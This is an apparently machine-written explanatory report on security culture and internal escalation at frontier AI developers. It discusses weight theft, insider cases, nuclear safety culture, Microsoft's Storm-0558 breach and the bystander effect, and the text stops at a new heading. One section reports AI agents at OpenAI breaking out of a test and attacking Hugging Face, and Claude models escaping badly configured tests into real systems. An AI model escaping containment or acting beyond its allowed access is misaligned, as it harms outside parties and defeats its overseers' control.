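# Security Culture and Internal Escalation at Frontier AI Developers

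## What is being protected, and what security culture means

Security culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation treats the risk of theft, sabotage and misuse by an adversary. The idea developed in the nuclear industry. It now matters to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, because their most valuable possession is a set of files that many employees work close to every day.

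Technical controls on the files fail in ordinary ways. Someone shares a password to meet a deadline, or notices that half the company can access a restricted server but assumes the team in charge already knows. Escalation means taking an unresolved concern to someone with more authority or independence. Whether staff escalate depends a good deal on what they think will happen to the concern and to them if they raise it.

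### Weights, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

The files hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts these numbers over enormous amounts of data until the model performs well, so the weights contain the results of everything the developer paid for, including computing time, data and engineers' improvements. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and pays only to run the model, which the study puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

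A thief who has the weights also needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and chips to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might also infer it from the weights.

When a developer offers a model over the internet, it can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can do this only while the model runs on its own machines. Anyone with a copy elsewhere can ask it anything, retrain it to stop refusing, and pass it on. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked permanently, citing Meta's language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. Meta had been giving its model to approved researchers when a copy appeared online,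 and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer.

One physical fact favours the defender. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes a copy slow to move and easier to spot on the way out, and most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file. (Where a developer publishes its weights on purpose, there is nothing left to keep secret.)

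A rival company might want a copy of the model to save the cost of training its own. Criminals could demand a ransom, or use the model for fraud and hacking without being monitored. A foreign state might want it for its military or intelligence services, and can spend far more than a criminal to get it. A disgruntled employee may want money or revenge, and can already log in to the company's systems.

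### How an attacker would get them

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government information-security specialists and two people who worked on insider threats. An insider is anyone with authorised access who could cause harm, deliberately or by mistake. From the interviews and published literature, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct routes to the weights. The team included a route if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Most of the list therefore describes attacks that have happened somewhere, though rarely to an AI company.

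Many of the routes are technical, such as unpatched software, stolen credentials or a compromised supplier. Others work through people:

- An attacker bribes an employee who has access.
- He extorts one, with a threat or with compromising material.
- He plants a candidate, sending his own person through the company's hiring process.
- He recruits an employee while hiding whom he works for, so that someone who would never help a foreign intelligence service believes that he is advising an investor or doing a friend a favour.

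Each of these ends with a person using valid credentials, quite possibly to do something the job permits. Intrusion detection software has little evidence to work with in such cases, and a colleague may have more.

RAND also stresses that much insider risk comes from people who mean no harm. An engineer might copy weights to a less protected machine because the experiment runs faster there, or open the wrong attachment. This point matters even more in RAND's sequel on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 attack vectors, and the study's participants rated the human ones as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. The report singles out employees who let something slip in casual conversation, in a conference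 talk or at a party. This finding applies only partly to weights, which are too large to pass on in conversation, but an engineer can easily mention which cluster holds the model and who has the keys.

The 2024 study also defines five security levels. A developer reaches a level when its defences would probably stop attackers of the matching class.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
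|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

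The early steps are conventional: keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and setting up a programme against insider threats. But in 2024 the RAND team thought developers could not reach the fifth level without more time and help from national-security agencies.

These levels provide a vocabulary for planning, not measured failure rates. The feasibility scores behind them are rough averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the team encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong.

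### Where developers stand in 2026

Outsiders know little about which security measures frontier developers have in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who study the industry closely, guess that the measures at the lower levels match practices that most of these developers "might already be implementing".

For insights, level three adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme, segmented networks and supplier checks. The paper describes these as steps that developers can likely begin today, which suggests that some have not finished them. Levels four and five would require isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some of this may be impossible without government help, and the paper advises any company that expects to need it to start planning the slow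 items now. Protecting insights also depends on first having adequate security for the weights, so developers cannot treat the two as separate problems.

### Two insider cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential details of the company's AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. A 2025 indictment put the number of files above 1,000. They covered technology for training models, including chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, but contained no model weights. During this period he was discussing a post as chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that,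 according to prosecutors, he told Google about neither. They also alleged that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make it seem that he was at the office.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, during the months in question, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. Chhabria, who had called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", sentenced him on 1 September to 12 months less a day. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him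 (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The uploads went on for almost a year. The badge is more instructive, if the allegation is right. An electronic reader would have logged a valid badge, so it took a person to notice that somebody else was carrying it, and that person would probably have had no responsibility for security.

The defendant in the other case has only been charged, and has pleaded not guilty. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco, plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, hid it there about two days earlier, in a room he was not authorised to enter. On 5 October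 security staff found a second recorder in a bag that also held his wallet and ID. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October.

The suspicion of espionage that surrounded the arrest has since weakened. In October prosecutors told the court that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. His lawyers replied that he was seeking US citizenship and had an upcoming naturalisation interview, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The judge, Alex Tse, kept him in custody. By mid-November prosecutors said that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen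 trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and ordered his release on a $1 million bond.

At that same hearing, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer can hold trade secrets without having stolen them, and the defence expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". Alfozan faces one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the trial is set for 20 January 2027 before the same judge, Chhabria, though the defence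 has since said it will ask for a delay.

Two cases cannot show how common this is, and the public hears only about insiders whom an employer caught and a prosecutor chose to charge. As far as is known, neither man took model weights. But both had passed a hiring process and held a valid badge, and in the San Francisco case, staff found the device.

### Safety culture

The idea that alertness of this kind belongs to an organisation, and that managers can build it or let it decay, goes back to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Later that year the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the accident. The group's 1991 report *Safety Culture* defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure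 that safety issues receive the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. The mention of organisations matters because a manager does not create a safety culture by telling people to be careful while the schedule and the bonuses reward something else.

The group's revised account of Chernobyl shows what it had in mind. At first it mostly blamed the operators, but in 1992 it gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including a flaw that meant inserting the control rods could, in some conditions, briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. Engineers had observed this at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers informed other plants, but the promised changes did not follow, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Three years after the flaw was observed, the operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button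 without understanding what it might do.

American regulators and plant operators later broke the idea into observable traits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 policy statement describes safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit together to put safety above competing goals, and lists nine traits. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, published its own version in 2012. It added a tenth trait, decision-making, and sorted the ten into three groups.

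| Group | Trait | What people do where it is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety |
| | Questioning attitude | People challenge assumptions and look into anything odd |
| | Safety communication | People keep safety in view when they talk about work |
| Managers | Leadership values and actions | Leaders show the priority in what they decide and do |
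| | Decision-making | Decisions that affect safety are systematic and thorough |
| | Respectful work environment | People trust and respect one another |
| Systems | Continuous learning | The organisation seeks out lessons and applies them |
| | Problem identification and resolution | Staff find problems early and fix them according to their significance |
| | Environment for raising concerns | People speak up without fear of retaliation |
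| | Work processes | Managers plan and control work so that it stays safe |

A policy statement does not bind a plant as a regulation would, and the traits are hard to measure. They are useful here because they turn the vague word "culture" into questions one can ask of a particular company. Did anyone challenge the last exception to the access rules? Who fixed the last problem reported by someone outside the team, and how long did it take?

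### Nuclear security culture

In 2008 the IAEA published a counterpart for theft and sabotage, a guide called *Nuclear Security Culture*. It draws on the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's layered model of culture, in which visible conduct rests on what people take for granted.

The bottom layer of the IAEA's model is the belief that a credible threat exists and that security is important. Principles for making decisions form the next layer, followed by management systems, which include a written security policy, clear responsibilities, training, information protection, continuing checks on whether staff remain trustworthy, drills and self-assessment. The visible layer is the behaviour of leaders and staff. Leaders set expectations, oversee the work and involve their staff. Staff follow procedures, cooperate, take responsibility and stay vigilant, which includes reporting what looks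 wrong.

The layers help with diagnosis. Suppose that researchers at an AI developer keep lending each other their badges. If no rule forbids it, or if a replacement badge takes a week, the fault lies in the systems and a manager can fix it fairly quickly. If the rule is clear but the researchers do not believe that anyone would go to such trouble to rob them, they will mostly respond to a stricter rule by hiding the habit. The model rests on expert judgement and Schein's theory. It is a sensible way to organise an inquiry, but it is not proof that companies with the right beliefs lose fewer secrets.

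### How the two can conflict

Safety culture and security culture overlap a great deal. Both depend on committed leaders and on staff who question what they see and report it. They differ because safety specialists guard against accidents, while security specialists guard against adversaries, who may exploit what they learn about a weakness. Safety specialists therefore want knowledge of a weakness to spread as widely as possible, so that others can check their own equipment. Security specialists want it to reach only those who need it, a rule known as need-to-know. The IAEA's guide acknowledges that because security deals with deliberate acts, it calls for habits, including confidentiality, that safety culture does not emphasise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation, the division of information so that few people hold all of it, the central principle for protecting insights,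 and tighten it from the second level upwards. Compartmentalisation also means that fewer people know enough to notice a mistake.

An engineer might discover that another team's test account can read the full weights of the company's most capable model. If she were trained in safety, she would post the finding where every team can see it, so that each can check its own accounts. But until someone closes the hole, any dishonest colleague, or any outsider who has taken over a colleague's login, could use the post to get the weights. A security officer would rather she told three people, but if twenty other teams had copied the same settings, they wouldn't learn that their accounts were exposed too. The usual compromise is to tell the security team at once, close the hole, search for others like it, and only then tell everyone. This works as long as the security team does tell everyone, but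 the other teams have no way of knowing if it doesn't.

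## What leaders must do themselves

Employees learn a company's real priorities from what its leaders do when two goals conflict. They see which projects get engineers, which launches are delayed for security reasons, who gets promoted, and which rules the executives skip. When these decisions contradict the written policy, most people go by the decisions.

Microsoft shows how far a company's practice can drift from a leader's instruction, even when nobody cancels it. In 2002 its co-founder Bill Gates e-mailed the whole workforce that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". In 2021, after a large outage of its cloud services, the company stopped manually replacing certain secret keys that protect customers' accounts, though it had not finished the system that would replace them automatically. In 2023 hackers used one of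 the old keys to read the e-mail of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from Gates's principle.

Five choices show what the nuclear industry's trait of "leadership values and actions" would mean at an AI developer.

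### The choices staff can see

Executives should accept the same access limits as everyone else. The chief executive's account should not be able to read the weights unless his work requires it. Attackers go after senior people. The Russian group whose intrusion Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 got into highly sensitive corporate e-mail accounts. At OpenAI, according to a court filing described by The Indian Express, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room had also used an internal AI tool to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If executives are exempt, the people who grant access also learn that a request from the top skips the checks, which helps anyone who can imitate the chief executive. Executives sometimes need unusual access, for example during an incident, and they can apply for it as an engineer would, with a reason, an end date and a log entry.

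Somebody must be able to stop work on security grounds, and staff should know who it is. Suppose that on a Friday evening a team wants to copy a model to a new data centre where the access controls are unfinished, because a customer expects it on Monday. If the security officer can only advise, the project lead weighs her advice against his own launch. With the power to stop the copy, she can hold it until he persuades her or gets the chief executive to overrule her in writing. It should be in writing because people will agree on the phone to things they would not sign. She may be wrong, and idle chips are expensive, so a sensible rule might let her first stop last a day or two and require her to justify anything longer.

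OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a related process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviews are a useful check on models, but they would not obviously catch the copy on Friday evening.

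Leaders should set a written rule for conflicts between security and deadlines before those conflicts arise. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave staff such a rule in a May 2024 memo, which the company published as *Prioritizing security above all else*. He wrote that for anyone facing a trade-off between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security" (quoted in CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft*). He added that this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features or support for old systems.

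The rule is easy to remember, but nobody can follow it literally, since almost every feature adds some risk and the company still ships features. An engineer who finds a small weakness just before a deadline will have to guess whether Nadella meant the rule to cover her case. The review board's wording, that staff should assess and address security risks before they deploy a new feature, is more workable, but it doesn't specify who decides that a risk is small enough. A better rule for a developer would name that person, list the conditions that always block a release (such as an unexplained read of the model weights), and require a record of each exception with an expiry date. Anyone who reads the record could then see whether exceptions have become normal practice.

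Pay and promotion should depend on security too, but it is easy to choose the wrong measure. If a manager's bonus falls with every weakness found in her team, she will want her team to find fewer, or at least to write fewer down. It makes more sense to reward how quickly a team fixes what people report, and whether the fixes hold when someone tests them. Promotions probably influence more people than bonuses do, because colleagues usually don't know each other's bonuses but they all hear who was promoted. If an engineer who delayed a launch to fix a vulnerability never gets another important project, others will conclude that doing the same would hurt their careers.

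Finally, the security chief should report to the board of directors in person and, for part of each meeting, without the chief executive in the room. If he reports through a manager who is also responsible for the product schedule, that manager summarises his findings, someone above her summarises the summary, and each version becomes a little milder without anybody lying. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) cites employees who said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. Such delegation is common, and Brockman is a senior executive, but at Microsoft the review board asked the chief executive and the directors themselves to oversee the security work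 "directly and closely".

### Microsoft after Storm-0558

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for the hacking group behind the 2023 intrusion. The review board links the group to the Chinese government. When someone logs in to Microsoft's e-mail service, the company's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The service admits anyone whose token has a valid signature, so a thief who has the key can forge tokens that it will accept.

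The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021 but did not. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made the service accept it for organisations' accounts too, so the group could open essentially any mailbox on the service. The group got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

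State Department staff, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion in June 2023, using an alert they had written themselves. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

The board called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture "inadequate". Several of its reasons are technical, and one could read them as plain engineering mistakes. Others are harder to read that way:

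- Managers stopped replacing keys by hand and did not give priority to the automatic system, and no alert told anyone that an old key was still valid.
- Other large cloud providers had reworked their identity systems after attacks in 2009, in which industry investigators saw the same group's hand, and had controls that Microsoft lacked.
- In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of the theft, soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it, and left the post uncorrected until March 2024. The company told the board that the errors were "not material". Its customers, meanwhile, had reason to think that Microsoft had found the hole and closed it.

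The board inferred its verdict on Microsoft's culture from the company's decisions. It interviewed companies, agencies and experts, but it judged Microsoft after a disaster, when every postponement looks worse than it did at the time. It conceded that any one of the failings might be understandable on its own. But hindsight does not account for the criticism of Microsoft's slow correction, which came after the intrusion, when the whole industry was watching.

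The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan with dates, hold senior officers to it, and consider giving security work priority over new features until the company had made substantial improvements. Microsoft had already announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. On 3 May 2024, the day of Nadella's memo, it expanded the initiative and promised to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress against security plans and milestones (Microsoft, 2024).

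The rest of the staff came next. In a memo reported in Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*, the head of personnel, Kathleen Hogan, told employees that security would be a "Core Priority" for each of them in Microsoft's performance review tool. She insisted that this was not a box-ticking exercise. Neowin's *Microsoft makes security a Core Priority and part of employee performance reviews* reports that the assessment affects bonuses and salary increases.

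Nadella's own pay was a more confusing signal. He asked the directors to halve one element of it, yet Fortune (2024) found that his total package rose by more than $30 million over the previous year, and the directors praised him for reaffirming security as the top priority. The increase presumably reflected the company's results and share price. Still, an employee who had just learned that security now affected her own bonus would have seen both the cut he requested and the overall increase, and she probably remembered the increase.

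It is difficult for outsiders to establish how much has changed since, because most of the figures come from Microsoft. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative* reports that the company's second progress report claimed the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months and said that 99% of employees had completed mandatory training. BusinessWorld's *A commitment to a safer future for the Philippines* shows that the first report had already used the 34,000 figure, so it does not indicate growth, and it measures effort rather than results. By Microsoft's own count, five of 28 objectives were near completion and 12 had made significant progress, which leaves 11 less advanced. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) claims steady progress in every area, and the company issued another report in July 2026.

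Outside opinion is divided. Rob Joyce, who sat on the review board, wrote days after its report came out that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to clear out old technology (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* is more sceptical. It says the firm seems sincere, but points out that Microsoft halted development of its core software after Gates's e-mail and did not do so this time, while rushing to put AI into everything.

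Microsoft has continued to have security incidents. The Russian intrusion became public two months after the initiative began, too early to count against it. In July 2025 hackers, some of whom Microsoft linked to China, broke into organisations' SharePoint document servers through flaws that the company's first patches had not fully closed. A company of Microsoft's size will always have incidents, so one more proves little about its culture. The number and age of the postponed fixes it has still not made would be more informative.

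### Davis-Besse and the cost of postponing

The nuclear industry has its own well-documented case of postponement at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor then run by a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks and concentrates. Through the 1990s workers found boric acid deposits on the lid of the reactor vessel, but the structure around the lid left too little room to inspect or clean it properly. Engineers proposed cutting larger access openings, and managers postponed the work several times.

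In August 2001, after inspectors had found cracks at similar plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked operators to check the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. It wanted operators of the most vulnerable reactors to do this by the end of the year. The company asked to wait for its planned refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002, and they agreed on 16 February. In March, workers discovered that acid leaking from a cracked tube had eaten a hole about the size of an American football through the steel lid, which was more than 15 centimetres thick. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the pressure of the reactor.

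The commission's lessons-learned task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the plant had failed to ensure that safety issues received appropriate attention. The company's own inquiry blamed a focus on production set by management and a habit of doing the minimum the rules required. The commission's inspector general found that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision to let the plant run into February. In 2005 the commission proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest to date. The company had bargained for weeks of extra operation, and the reactor then stayed shut for about two years.

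The managers at Davis-Besse repeatedly decided that the openings could wait for the next shutdown. Each decision was fairly reasonable, and they never had to decide that production mattered more than safety. Microsoft's pause in replacing keys followed the same pattern. An AI developer might similarly put off removing a shared account until after the next training run. A leader can guard against this by giving every postponed fix an owner and a date, and by allowing only a more senior person to move the date a second time.

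### Years of warnings at OpenAI

On 3 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that security warnings inside OpenAI went back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), employees took their concerns to top executives and the board of directors, and some became convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

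One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Another was that it kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, ordinary tools for sharing code and messages. Three of the sources said that employees often modified the company's internal tools, including the sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) where researchers try out new models, but that the company had not regularly reviewed the tools' security.

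In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the danger that China could infiltrate the company. The Indian Express, which carried a fuller version of the Reuters text, reports that he shared it with some directors after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That is unlikely to have reassured the people who were complaining about how much the whole company could read. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the big repository.

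OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". On some of the specific points, the company said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the large repository does not contain model weights. It said it had thanked the Hacktron researchers and taken steps against similar attacks, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly under Stuckey, who arrived in October 2024.

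All five sources are anonymous, and unhappy employees, current or former, are more likely to talk to reporters. But OpenAI's reply mostly concerns the present, and even if the company reviews its tools regularly now, it may well not have done so in 2023. Frenkel and colleagues had described a similar pattern five weeks earlier, including e-mailed warnings about model testing and outside researchers who said that the company at first disregarded the flaws they reported. The two accounts may share sources, so they can't be treated as fully independent. It seems reasonably safe to conclude that employees repeatedly warned OpenAI's leaders, and that some of those employees came to believe the company put speed first. It is less clear whether the leaders ignored the warnings or weighed them and disagreed, and staff who heard nothing back would have had no way to tell.

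### The case for speed and open research

Some people at these companies would accept the description and defend the choice. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing how they think, and it is not clear that he approves. Their reasoning is presumably that a developer that falls behind loses customers, investors and its best researchers, and then has less money to spend on security or anything else. The lead would also pass to a rival that may be more careless.

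Machine learning developed in universities, where researchers discuss their work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep some of that openness because it attracts staff and helps produce breakthroughs. A researcher who can read everyone's code may discover that another team has already solved her problem, but if she has to request access first, she probably won't know what to ask for.

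*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) warns that overly strict government requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. But it also examines seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and finds that the bodies behind them acted because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. If that holds for AI, DePue's observation explains why the companies need outside pressure more than it defends them.

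The case for speed is weakest for model weights. Moving fast makes a finished model more valuable to steal, and protecting the file slows down few people, since most staff never need to read it. The balance is closer for research ideas. An idea stolen today may be stale in six months if its owner keeps moving, and restricting each researcher to part of the code hinders hundreds of people every day. A developer could consistently lock down the weights and stay fairly open about much of the rest. That position is harder to defend now that AI agents can search a vast, messy repository that was once too large for intruders to search.

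### Moving engineers after an incident

In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI had many of its engineers work on security. One of Reuters's sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of the production engineers. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* calls them product engineers. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says that a quarter of the developers set aside some time, which is quite a different commitment from reassignment.

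OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a page on what appears to be the same sprint, puts the number at more than 250 people, who worked with the urgency of an incident response. It charts five weeks of serious findings that staff marked as completed or resolved. It includes the useful caveat that a completed entry does not prove that a fix is in place or that anyone independent has checked it.

Anthropic had similar incidents to respond to. Its review after the Hugging Face attack found three cases in which its Claude models had got out of badly configured tests and into real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*. In late October the security start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as some business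 contacts and basic account records. Comparing how seriously the two developers responded would require knowing how many engineers each moved, from what work, for how long, and what those engineers fixed. Published accounts disagree even on which engineers OpenAI moved.

On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was planning its next internal security sprint, with Cathedral as a partner. Reuters had already asked the company for comment on its story, which appeared the next day. The timing looks suspicious, but a partnership with a security firm takes time to arrange, so OpenAI may only have published the post sooner than planned.

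Moving engineers after an incident is the right thing to do, but it reveals little about priorities because almost any management would do it, and the sprint is temporary. Better evidence comes once the incident is out of the news. Observers can then see whether some of the engineers stay, with a budget for the following year, and whether the people who gave the early warnings have gained authority or left. The best single test is probably whether the company fixes the weaknesses that employees had reported before July, including those that played no part in the incident. If it does, it has started to act on what its staff tell it, rather than fixing only the weaknesses that the agents used.

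Delay is another useful sign, because it means a company is giving up something it wants. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August OpenAI slowed its testing and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. In November OpenAI said that it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Staff will have noticed these delays, but the delays mostly concern what the models might do. A company can become much stricter about containing its models while a great many employees can still read its research. The public evidence from OpenAI on theft and insiders is thinner. It consists of some restricted repositories, regular reviews of internal tools, and a sprint whose results nobody outside the company has verified.

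## Making it a duty to escalate beyond one's own job

Leaders can fix only the weaknesses they hear about, and the person who notices one often doesn't work in security. A researcher might come across an open server while looking for something else, or a receptionist might see a familiar badge on an unfamiliar person. Many companies invite staff to report such things, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks them to. A duty to escalate is stricter because it requires staff to pass certain concerns on, so someone who knowingly keeps quiet has broken a rule.

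### Why people keep quiet

The most common reason people don't report problems outside their own job is probably that they assume the system's owner already knows. They are often right, which makes the habit hard to break. An engineer who has twice reported a problem the owner had known about for months will hesitate to report a third.

People also fear looking ignorant. Someone outside the security team may not be able to tell a security hole from a deliberate design choice, and asking reveals this. Asking is even harder if a senior engineer set up the server, because the question can sound like an accusation and the person asking may need that engineer's support for her next project.

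This can happen even when people care. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew of the hazards behind many famous disasters and did not act on them, and they say workers across the technology industry will recognise cultures of "no bad news". The warnings may look clearer in hindsight, since it is easy to find the person who knew after a disaster, but it is still worth asking why so many of them went no further.

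### Five witnesses are no better than one

The classic experiment on this is in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). The experimenters put each student alone in a room to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of the recorded students mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student could not know what the others were doing. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and get help, and stopped waiting after six minutes.

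Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student thought were listening. The last column of the table uses their formula for the chance that at least one witness reports, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that a given witness reports and n is the number of witnesses.

| Witnesses, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the voice went silent | Average time to report | Chance that at least one reports |
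|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

If each of five witnesses has a 69% chance of staying in their room, the chance that all five stay is 0.69^5, or about 16%. The victim would therefore get help about 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as with a single witness. The four extra people also made help slower. After 45 seconds, a lone witness had helped about half the time, while no group of five would have produced any help.

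Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still trying to decide whether to help. But nobody who had failed to act within three minutes of the fit helped later.

These figures are uncertain, partly because the 31% represents only four of 13 students. If two more had reported, the chance of a report from a group of five would be about 95%, and if two fewer had, about 57%. The formula also assumes that witnesses act independently, which colleagues usually don't. If all five believe that the owner knows, they will all stay silent, and the chance of a report could fall towards the 31% for a single person.

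Some differences between an office and the laboratory are encouraging. Colleagues can ask one another whether anyone has reported a problem, though they can also see that nobody seems worried and relax. They have months to report it rather than minutes. In the experiment, 62% of the students in the largest groups eventually reported, which by the same formula makes a report from at least one person nearly certain. But an open server is a less obvious emergency than a person choking and calling for help, and employees may risk more by reporting than the embarrassment the students risked.

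Darley and Latané's experiment cannot predict how many engineers would report a weakness, but it gives a reason to doubt that somebody is bound to speak up just because many people can see the problem. If each of the five witnesses had behaved like a lone witness, the chance that none of them reported the emergency would have been less than one in 10,000. A duty to escalate is meant to bring people closer to that behavior by having everyone act as though nobody else had noticed. Darley and Latané did not test whether a written rule can do this.

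### Columbia: the engineers who asked for pictures

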